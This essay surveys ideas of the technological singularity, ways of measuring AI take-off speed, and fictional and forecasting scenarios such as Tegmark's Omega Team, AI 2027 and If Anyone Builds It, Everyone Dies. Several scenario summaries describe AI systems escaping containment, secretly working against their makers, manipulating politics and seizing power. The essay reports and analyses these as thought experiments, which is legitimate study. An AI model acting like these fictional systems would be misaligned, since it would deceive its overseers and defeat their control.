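# How the singularity is imagined to arrive: collaborating computer scientists, sudden jumps and the speed of AI take-off

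## What "singularity", "superintelligence" and "take-off" mean

The technological singularity is an imagined future point when machine-driven progress becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Most accounts of it depend on superintelligence, meaning a mind, or a system of minds, that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s. In rough outline, the familiar story is that a group of computer scientists works together, a machine crosses some threshold of ability, and the world then changes quickly.

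### Who the collaborating scientists are

People read that story in two ways. In the first, the computer scientists are human. They work together to build the machine, which then determines how fast progress continues, so how well they collaborate mainly affects when the threshold is reached. In the second, the scientists are AI systems. Thousands or millions of them split up research problems and combine the answers, and their collaboration is itself the superintelligence, even if no single system outdoes a good human researcher. How efficiently they collaborate then also affects the speed of progress after the threshold. Both could happen, one after the other.

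The idea of an artificial collective is old. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician Irving John Good (1962) expected intelligent machines to communicate so closely that they would act as a single machine. With tight enough links, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several." He thought they would have an advantage over human committees, whose members have to communicate by speech. In a note, he also raised the worry that a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might run into insurmountable organisational problems, as firms and countries can when they grow too large. He thought the facts that suggested this had better explanations, but the same worry applies to any large research team.

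In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He meant wisdom and dealing with other people as well as creative work in science. An ensemble of networked computers could qualify, but companies and the scientific community could not, because he did not regard them as intellects and because they do many things worse than one human brain does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

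Bostrom's definition would therefore exclude a million AI researchers who worked together as loosely as human scientists do, however much they discovered, but it might include them if they were tightly linked. His conversation example seems weak for machines, because an AI collective could presumably choose one member to answer questions within seconds.

### Where the words come from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever-accelerating progress of technology and changes in human life, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines, and Ulam did not make clear which of the two men chose the word. In mathematics, a function takes almost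 every possible value near an essential singularity, rather than simply shooting up to infinity. It is unclear whether either man had that distinction in mind.

The idea that machines would bring about the singularity came from Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote of an "explosion" that would begin once a machine was good enough to design a better one. In his 1962 essay he used "explosive" to mean far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science, and guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. The full phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Today the phrase means that AI systems greatly accelerate AI progress by improving AI, so that years of advances happen in months or less.

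The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) linked the singularity to superhuman intelligence in *What is the Singularity?*, an essay better known as *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technological progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He used the word for the point at which people would have to discard their old models of the world. He also added the best-known detail of the laboratory scene, that the event might surprise even the researchers who triggered it while believing they were only adjusting some parameters.

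### Three senses of "singularity"

By the 2000s the word was used in so many ways that Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings. In one of them, the singularity is the moment when growth is fastest, just before it begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most people expect the word to mean. Three senses matter for arguments about AI.

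In Vinge's sense, the singularity is a limit to prediction. We cannot know what a mind much cleverer than ours will do, so we cannot know what a world full of such minds will look like. This sense doesn't require a particular growth rate. The second sense, associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is ever-accelerating change, in which each generation of technology helps to produce the next one sooner. The third sense is the mathematical one of a vertical asymptote, where a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date.

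It is easy to confuse the last two, because any steep exponential curve looks vertical if the chart is long enough. Suppose that something doubles every year. Then it grows without limit, but on any given date it is still finite, and no year differs in kind from the year before. Now suppose instead that the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on. An infinite number of doublings then fits into two years:

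$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 2$$

A stock that grows at a rate proportional to its current size follows the first pattern. If the rate is proportional to the size raised to any power above one, growth has an asymptote, and a power of two gives exactly the halving in this example. Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, believe real progress could become infinite, and he regrets that the word has led some critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He thinks a model with an asymptote can still be a good guide to growth for a while, and that something outside the model must take over before the date when the model reaches infinity.

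The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the field a little differently, into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon (Vinge's limit to prediction) and the intelligence explosion. The three support each other in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, someone who extends a smooth curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, claims to predict what Vinge held to be unpredictable and assumes that the AI would not speed the curve up.

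People still confuse the different meanings of "singularity". In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared that the singularity was under way, but described the transition as one continuous exponential without a decisive tipping point. His statement is coherent if "singularity" means accelerating change, but not if it has its mathematical meaning, because an exponential has no singular point.

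### Measuring take-off

Take-off is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Arguments over whether it will be fast or slow often go wrong at the start because writers choose different start and end points, and some don't measure speed by elapsed time at all.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified take-offs by how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, a slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts adds that the criteria for when a take-off has happened are generally ambiguous.

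Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test in which take-off counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow take-off would be fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades.

The forum post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that the test could give the wrong result. AI might improve gradually for years while making up a tiny part of the economy, and show up in the output figures only when it was about to transform everything. Christiano's reply includes a simple model that shows where the boundary between slow and fast lies. In the model, AI systems are perfect substitutes for people, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles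 within a year when AI output grows from one to three times human output, which raises the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI output was only 1/81 of human output, so the total was about one unit. With ordinary growth in human output included, world output had therefore already doubled over those four years, so the take-off counts as slow.

If AI output grows much more than threefold a year, the take-off counts as fast. At fivefold growth, for example, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only a third of human output, too early for a four-year doubling to have come first. Christiano also conceded that the classification depends on how one values AI research relative to other mental work, so the same take-off could be fast under some reasonable measures of output and slow under others.

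Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, uses a third measure, which starts earlier than Bostrom's. It begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when AI could readily automate every one of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find the change profitable and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. There must also be enough computing power to run the copies of the AI. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. At 5%, a single success such as automated driving could be enough to mark the start of take-off, and by 50% the world might already be changing beyond recognition. Davidson's period ends close to where Bostrom's begins, so two people who use these measures may be talking about consecutive periods. Davidson chose the earlier period because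 he thought most of the disagreement was about it.

A hypothetical case shows how much the verdicts can differ. Suppose AI improves steadily for twelve years, but licensing and liability rules keep almost all of it out of use, and world output grows at 3% a year. Then governments lift the rules and firms deploy AI everywhere at once.

| Year | Share of cognitive tasks AI could automate | World output (year 0 = 100) |
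|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100 |
| 4 | 45% | 113 |
| 8 | 75% | 127 |
| 12 | 100% | 143 |
| 13 | 100% | 290 |

Suppose also that no single AI system far surpasses the best humans until year 37. This take-off lasts twelve years by Davidson's measure, four times his central estimate. It lasts 25 years by Bostrom's measure, which makes it clearly slow. It is fast by Christiano's test, because output more than doubles in the thirteenth year and had never come close to doubling in any four-year period before that.

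Even by Bostrom's definition, the speed of the take-off depends on which scientists one pictures. Anyone who already counts a vast collective of cooperating human-level systems as a superintelligence could end the take-off around year 13, reducing its length from 25 years to one.

### Speed, continuity and concentration

People often use "fast take-off" to imply two things besides a short elapsed time. One is that progress will be discontinuous, with a jump well above the earlier trend. The other is that progress will be concentrated, with one project getting far ahead of all the others.

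A take-off can be continuous and still be fast. The review *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Everest, which is continuous because each point is barely higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but so steep that nobody would want to ski down it. The reviewer had been among those who called Davidson's sort of scenario "slow", although it takes AI from a fifth of human jobs to all of them in about three years.

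Steady progress can also look like a sudden jump. Sandberg describes a model in which machine ability rises by the same amount every year. For a long time the machines are far below people, and observers barely notice the improvement. Then the machines cross the narrow range between a dull human and a brilliant one, and the change seems sudden. So anyone claiming a discontinuity needs to specify a scale and a trend line, just as anyone claiming a speed needs to specify a start and an end.

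Concentration is another separate variable. A single company could pull away from its rivals over ten years of smooth progress. If the discoverers of a sudden breakthrough published it, every laboratory could have it within weeks. Sandberg makes a similar distinction between a local singularity, in which one entity or small group takes off, and a global one that involves the whole economy. Good assumed that there would be several machines at first and thought it desirable to end up with one, controlled by the United Nations. He suggested that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would presumably decide to connect to each other.

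### Recursive self-improvement

A fast take-off is supposed to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build better ones still. This term too is used in very different ways, which two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, compared in a July 2026 note. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply it to any feedback in which a model's abilities help to improve models. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Favaro and Clark for growth that is fully autonomous.

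Using an AI system to debug training code meets the loosest of these standards but falls far short of the strictest. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there. The METR researchers stopped using the term for technical purposes. They ask instead how strong the feedback is, which someone could try to estimate, and whether it is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

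Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three feedback loops by what the AI systems improve. In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms, code and data are enough to drive rapid and accelerating progress. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI-driven advances in chip design, and a full-stack explosion needs AI to improve chip production as well. Forethought expects automation to reach the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. If the software loop is too weak to accelerate on its own, an explosion could still come later through the slower loops.

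## Stories and scenarios of how a singularity arrives

Most people know the singularity from stories rather than definitions. A story is weak evidence about the future, but it sets out a specific sequence of events, so readers can check whether each event could follow from the one before. It helps to ask of every story who builds the machine and whether they hide it, whether it is one mind or many copies, what sets off the jump, how long the jump lasts, and who notices.

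### A summer workshop, an awakening and a smooth curve

The idea of a chosen group of scientists advancing AI together is as old as the term "artificial intelligence". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) suggested that ten men spend two months of the following summer studying the subject at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, which included getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They listed self-improvement as a separate topic and remarked that a truly intelligent machine would probably do something of the kind, but they did not predict an intelligence explosion.

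The workshop went ahead in 1956 but produced no advance on that scale. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had largely written its best-known program, the Logic Theorist, before the summer began. In the proposal, McCarthy and colleagues thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good programs, more than the speed and memory of computers. Recent scenarios reverse this, with programming becoming almost effortless and computing power running short.

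By 1993 Vinge could imagine a singularity with no team behind it. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that are "awake", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Of the ways to combine people with machines, he thought the Internet was developing fastest and might reach superhuman intelligence before anything else. He believed the computer systems of the time would already have collapsed under their own complexity without Usenet, an early discussion network where system administrators helped one another. On the network route, the collaborating computer scientists would be part of the superintelligence.

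Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he discussed its aftermath in terms of days or months. He did not say what waking up would consist of or what anyone could measure to tell whether it had happened. Billions of people have since joined the network, and nobody has identified a moment when it woke up.

Sudden awakening also suits films. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, the computer scientist Charles Forbin and his team give control of America's nuclear missiles to a computer sealed inside a mountain. Soon after they switch it on, it announces that there is a Soviet counterpart called Guardian. The two machines link up and exchange simple arithmetic, then soon mathematics that no scientist can follow. When the governments cut the link, the machines use their missiles to make the governments restore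 it. The film shows Good's idea of linked American and Russian machines going badly. Collaboration between the machines is the trigger, but the film never explains why connecting them should make them so much cleverer.

Kurzweil imagines the singularity arriving through steady progress, with no particular team or event setting it off. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extended long-run trends in computing power and concluded that machines would match human intelligence by 2029. People would then merge with machines, partly through tiny devices in the brain, and by 2045 the non-biological part of intelligence would vastly exceed the biological part. He kept both dates in his 2024 sequel. People could see this singularity coming, because each year's progress would follow from the last. The fall in the price of computing is well documented, but Kurzweil also has to assume that machine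 ability keeps pace with it, which is much harder to show from the data.

### The secret team

The forum post *Tracing the steps* describes Yudkowsky's 2011 scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", in which an AI system starts very small, rewrites its own source code and ends up outcompeting the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records his arguments with the economist Robin Hanson, on a blog in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. Hanson asked whether a small nucleus would really take control of everything, or whether the whole civilisation would take part.

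The physicist Max Tegmark wrote the fullest version of the secret-team story. It opens his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and Nautilus also published it as *The Last Invention of Man*. In the story, the chief executive of a large company has hand-picked a group of researchers, the Omega Team, whose colleagues think they are harmless dreamers. Because the Omegas have read Good on the intelligence explosion, they make their AI, Prometheus, extremely good at programming AI systems and accept that it is poor at much else.

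They start Prometheus at nine o'clock on a Friday morning, having told their families that they are on a company retreat. It is slightly worse than they are at designing AI, but it does thousands of person-years of work in a few minutes. By ten it has completed a second version of itself, which is still below human level. By two in the afternoon the fifth version is far beyond all their benchmarks. That night they put the tenth version to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. It can do about half of the kinds of task on offer, and every dollar the team spends on rented computers earns back more than two.

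Customers pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles three times a day until the Omegas make around $1 million daily, the most they can take without attracting attention. They get there by Sunday, which is consistent with that rate if they start with a little over $10,000 on Friday evening. On Sunday night they watch an animated film that Prometheus has made. The next Friday the Omegas launch a streaming site, using invented film producers in Tiruchchirappalli and Yakutsk as a cover story, and after three months it brings in over $100 million a day. Prometheus then writes research reports on new hardware, which the Omegas present to hired engineers as the work of colleagues at other sites. *Prometheus Wired*, Impett's essay in the *New Left Review*, recounts the ending, in which Prometheus manipulates politics through online media and the company finally runs a world state.

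The human scientists collaborate closely until that Friday morning. Afterwards they mostly manage, hide and restrain what they have made. Their biggest decision is not to make computer games, the most obvious way to get rich, because a game needs full access to the player's computer and Prometheus might use that access to escape. Vinge would have thought this caution futile. He argued that a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its guards would eventually come up with helpful advice that also set it free, and the Omegas take advice from Prometheus for months.

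The weakest step comes earlier, between ten and two on the first day. Tegmark allows about an hour for an AI system to train and test a better design, which takes weeks or months of computing at today's leading laboratories. The rest of the plot could still work on a slower schedule, but the team might not be able to keep the project secret, since it would have to keep up its cover stories for years.

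### A company full of copies

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of one model. Each copy would be smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields and would work perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. The copies could work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do. Amodei thought this could arrive as early as 2026. He expected experiments, institutions and the physical world to slow the copies down, so that biology might make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years rather than in a week.

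In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman wrote that take-off had already started and called AI's help with AI research a larval form of recursive self-improvement. He described a change that everyone notices and then gets used to. Both men see unreleased systems that outsiders can't examine, and both need investors to believe in rapid progress. Their essays are better evidence of what the laboratories are aiming for than of what will happen.

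Neither essay explains how a million copies would organise their work. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tried to describe this month by month in *AI 2027*. In their scenario, AI systems speed up algorithmic progress by 50% at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, by early 2026. In January 2027 a better system, Agent-2, triples the pace, and each human researcher manages a team of AIs. China steals Agent-2 in February. In March thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain find two new methods. One lets the AI think in long lists of numbers instead of written words. The other trains it to reach quickly conclusions that previously required long, computation-heavy reasoning. The result is Agent-3, which programs better than any human.

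OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because programming was just one of the things holding it back. The company therefore trains Agent-3 in the skills it lacks, including teamwork. It gives a thousand copies some chips and a set of research problems, and scores them on what they achieve together.

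By June the AI copies form a corporation within the corporation, with its own divisions and managers. The best human researchers still contribute a little, but when they suggest an idea, the copies often reply that they tested it three weeks ago. In September OpenBrain, which had about 3,000 staff in early 2026, runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about fifty times human speed. Together they do the work of 15 million people, but algorithmic progress is only fifty times faster because the company doesn't have enough chips to run all the experiments. Superintelligence arrives in December, nine months after the superhuman programmer.

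For much of that time, few outsiders know what the company's AI can do. When Agent-2 appears, only the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and Chinese spies know its full abilities. OpenBrain promised to show British government testers its models before deployment, but it counts only outside release as deployment, so the testers see nothing. The public gets a weaker version of Agent-3 in July. In October, a leaked memo reveals that Agent-4 may be working against its makers. The story then has two endings. In one, the company races on, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down, and a small committee of executives and officials controls an obedient superintelligence.

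Yudkowsky himself has partly moved away from the scenario of an AI built in a basement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares describe a company that lets a new AI, Sable, think about hard problems overnight on 200,000 chips. The story still involves a secret, but now the AI keeps it from its builders. Sable escapes, multiplies, and gathers money and human helpers, and it becomes vastly more intelligent only late in the story.

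### Arrivals in public view

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark outline three possible futures, though they don't tell them as stories. In the first, AI stops improving, perhaps because larger models bring smaller gains or because chips and electricity run short, and today's systems spread through the economy. In the second, AI does most of the work of developing AI while people choose the directions and judge the results. In the third, AI systems design their own successors, the supply of computing power determines how fast AI improves, and people mostly check what a "virtual lab" of AI systems produces.

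Favaro and Clark think events are probably heading towards the second future, and they don't consider the first likely, because no ability they can measure has yet levelled off. This is fairly weak evidence that abilities won't level off later because, as they say, an S-shaped curve can look exponential until it bends.

Even the third future, in their account, need not feel sudden to most people. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the parts of a process that stay slow limit the speed of the whole. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, for example, the whole can go at most ten times faster. Anthropic has already met a version of this problem, since its AI system, Claude, writes code faster than people can review it. Outside the laboratory, more intelligence can't show what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. The singularity could therefore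 be well under way in one building while life in the surrounding city changes little.

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario it calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the plan would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

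The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of both scenarios, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They let AI improve up to a shared ceiling, which they raise in steps. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the best human minds. Billions of AIs then research, under guard, how to make AI trustworthy, and around 2040 people hand them a limited part of government, including the final say over nuclear weapons. *Introducing Plan A* gives a calculation that limits how long the delay can last: a cheating government would need a little over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with the untraced 1.5% of chips.

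### What changed between the stories

| Story | Who builds it | One mind or many | What sets off the jump | How long it takes | Who notices first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* (1970) | A government project, then its Soviet rival | Two machines that merge | A link between them | Days | The builders |
| Vinge's network (1993) | Nobody in particular | A network and its users | More connections and computing power | Hours to months | Perhaps nobody |
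| Kurzweil (2005) | The whole economy | People merged with machines | Nothing in particular | Decades | Everyone, gradually |
| Omega Team (2017) | A secret team in a company | One very fast mind | AI that can redesign itself | A day, then months to gain power | The team |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | A company with secret models | Hundreds of thousands of copies | Automated programming, then automated research | Nine months | Staff, some officials and spies |
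| Plan A (2026) | Companies under two governments | Billions of copies | A decision to go ahead | About a decade | Everyone |

In the older team stories, people collaborate to build a machine that then works alone. In *AI 2027*, most of the collaboration is among the machines. This change probably owes a lot to how developers now make AI. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, so a small team in a basement couldn't do it. A commenter on the forum post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also says that computing power turned out to matter far more than Yudkowsky had suggested. But a trained model is a file that its holder can copy, and running a copy takes far less computing power than training the model did. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain needs only 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3. A company that can afford to train such a system can therefore run a huge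 number of copies straight away.

The change also means that the AIs in the newer stories have to coordinate with each other, which Tegmark's Prometheus does not. The pace of progress in *AI 2027* depends on how well hundreds of thousands of copies divide up research without repeating each other's work, and on how much they can learn when chips for experiments are scarce. *AI 2027* assumes large losses on both counts and still reaches superintelligence within the year. Assuming larger losses could make the story much slower without changing its characters or events.

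### Dates that moved

*AI 2027* is named for the year its authors thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across the board. Their medians, the years by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were later. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030. In the scenario, going from roughly human-level AI engineers to AI better than everyone at everything takes a year, but they thought it could be up to five times faster or slower, taking from about ten weeks to five years.

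They have since moved their dates in both directions. In January 2026, Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. Its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would make them too early without showing that the technical reasoning was wrong.

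### What scenarios and tabletop exercises can do

Governments and think tanks usually write scenarios in sets. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six critical uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting stories. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* starts from two questions, whether AI research drives fast or gradual progress and whether one actor or several control it, and follows five scenarios to ten endings. Sets like these let officials test whether a policy would still work in very different worlds. The team behind *AI 2027* aimed instead to predict accurately. They wrote the first period as they thought it would go, then the next, until they reached an ending, and then discarded the whole draft and started again.

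They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. In these exercises, people play roles such as a company's leader, the American president, the Chinese government and the AI itself. In each turn they decide what their side does, and an organiser rules on the results. Players have to fill in steps that are easy to skip in a general argument. Someone who believes that "the government would step in" has to say which official acts, what that official does and who told them about the danger.

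Concrete detail in a scenario lets readers check whether a step is possible. In *AI 2027*, spies have to copy a file of about three terabytes without setting off alarms. They split it between some 25 servers, each of which sends out a little over 100 gigabytes. At one gigabyte a second, this takes about two minutes, and the servers together use only about a quarter of the data centre's outgoing capacity. The calculation removes one reason for calling such a theft impossible, though it doesn't show that one is likely.

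Details also make omissions easier to find. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later noticed that their forecasting model left out the time needed to retrain an AI system after someone discovers a better algorithm, a step that Tegmark also rushed. Adding this time made very fast take-offs less likely. In a comment on the announcement of *AI 2040*, one reader pointed out that the plan leaves out the possibility of a simple government takeover of the AI companies, although politicians would have strong motives for one.

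A scenario with dates can also be graded against events, unlike Vinge's waking network. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts real progress at roughly 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well. The predicted merger of China's AI projects into one national effort has not happened, and the authors consider public attention to AI their largest error, at least on the survey measure they chose. They are grading their own work, but anyone can repeat the exercise.

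However, writing more scenarios does not establish how probable any of them is. Six uncertainties with two possible answers each allow 64 combinations, and five stories cover only a few of them. Tabletop exercises have a similar limit. If 20 out of 25 games ended in a race between America and China, the result would reflect the players, the rules and the organiser rather than the likelihood of a race, because the games were not a random sample of possible futures. Authors also choose events for the sake of the story. In Plan A, America makes only good decisions, and Alexander admits that the intelligence explosion comes so soon after the 2040 handover "just for narrative flow". If the AI systems asked for more time, he would let them wait until 2100.

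### How detail lowers the odds

Every event an author adds to a story makes the whole story less likely. The table below uses a shortened plot in the style of *AI 2027*, with invented probabilities. Each figure in the middle column is the chance of that event if everything above it has happened.

| Event added to the story | Chance of this event | Chance of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates programming at a leading company by the end of 2028 | 60% | 60% |
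| Copies of it automate the rest of AI research within a year | 50% | 30% |
| One company is clearly ahead at that time | 60% | 18% |
| China has stolen that company's best model | 40% | 7.2% |
| Staff find signs that the AI is working against them | 40% | 2.9% |
| Someone leaks the evidence to a newspaper | 40% | 1.2% |

Each of these events is plausible, but the chance that all of them happen is about one in 87. Most readers would probably find the whole story more convincing than its first line alone, because each event helps explain the next.

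The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the effect in people who should have been able to avoid it. In 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The second scenario can't be more probable, since it requires the break and an invasion as well. But the second group's average estimate was 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14%. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the combination seem more likely to them.

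Critics can misuse the same arithmetic by treating the 1.2% in the last row, which is the chance of that exact plot, as the chance of a fast take-off. The claim that matters most for the speed of take-off is in the second row, at 30%, and it doesn't need a theft or a leak. Its full probability is higher, because AI might automate research two years after programming instead of one, or do so after 2028. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this distinction when they say they can't predict the path to disaster but can predict where it ends. The distinction is sound, but it means the story of Sable adds no support to their prediction, which has to rest on other arguments.

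It is also easy to set the middle column too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A single result can't refute a forecast of 2%, but the hurdles were clearly not independent, since a candidate strong enough to clear four of them is more likely to clear a fifth. The first two rows of the table are linked in the same way. If AI has automated programming by 2028, it has been improving quickly, so the chance that it soon automates the rest of AI research is higher than it looks from today.

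## Arguments for and against a sudden jump

The general argument for an intelligence explosion requires neither a specific scenario nor much data. People use it to support three increasingly strong claims: that AI systems will improve AI so much that years of progress happen in months, that this will begin suddenly, and that it will happen inside a single project, which then advances faster than the rest of the world. Some well-known critics reject only the third claim, so it helps to ask which claims each objection would refute if it were right.

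### Whether a machine could design a better one

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, though he didn't try to guess what principles the later machines would use.

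The argument skips a step, because a machine could be better than people at design and still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing step in *The Singularity*. If people designed the machine, it can't be better than the best machine people can design. A machine that is better than people at design could design a better one than that, and therefore one better than itself.

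Good compared the machine with any one person, however clever, but thousands of researchers design AI systems together, using decades of other people's results. A machine that beats each of them individually might be a worse designer than all of them combined. Running many copies of the machine could make up the difference if the copies work together well.

The AI researcher François Chollet argued against a sudden jump in a 2017 essay. He wrote that billions of human brains have existed and none has designed a greater intelligence on its own. In his view, what people can do depends on their bodies, their upbringing and above all a civilisation full of books, tools and other people. He concluded that improving a brain would soon stop helping, because its surroundings would limit what it could do. He accepted that civilisation improves itself, but thought it does so at a roughly steady pace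 because problems get harder as the effort grows.

Yudkowsky (2013) had already considered a similar objection in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He agrees that nobody should credit a single brain with electricity or nuclear weapons. But he thinks chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years, so culture alone can't explain human achievements either.

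He is less sure whether the ability to accumulate knowledge is a one-time gain for a species. People pass on what they know slowly and incompletely, so AI copies that share whole skills might gain enormously. But the first bit of sharing might bring most of the benefit. In one of his hypothetical cases, a thousand minds that pass on 1% of their thinking outperform a hundred million that pass on nothing, but a thousand that pass on everything can't outperform a hundred million that pass on 1%.

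If Chollet is right about brains and their surroundings, a lone mind that improves only itself won't produce an intelligence explosion. His point has much less force against a large society of AI systems, which could start with the whole of human culture and add to it. His claim that civilisation advances at a steady pace would rule out any kind of explosion, but this historical claim needs data to support it.

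### Whether the steps keep their size

Good's argument doesn't establish how large each improvement is or how long it takes. If each machine designs one that is 10% more capable, capability rises more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. That takes 98 years if a generation lasts two years, and less than a year if it lasts a week. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is still better than its designer, but capability never rises more than about 21% above where it started.

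Chalmers set out the argument so that readers could see which premise they wanted to deny:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If so, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If so, there will soon afterwards be AI at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse.

He gives two main arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, or simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. The second premise requires what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He says having children is not extendible, because getting better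 at conceiving them doesn't make them more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because researchers can improve the algorithm or extend the training.

The third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption. He supports it by arguing that small differences between people can have large results. His example is that Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. One comparison seems to me thin support for a general law, and Turing also had colleagues, training and decades of mathematical logic to draw on. But the thesis might only have to hold for a hundred or so steps, and it only has to hold for one type of AI system.

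Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It needs some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that improve with it. Scientific ability might improve with programming while wisdom or peacemaking lags, so an explosion in one ability could leave others almost unchanged.

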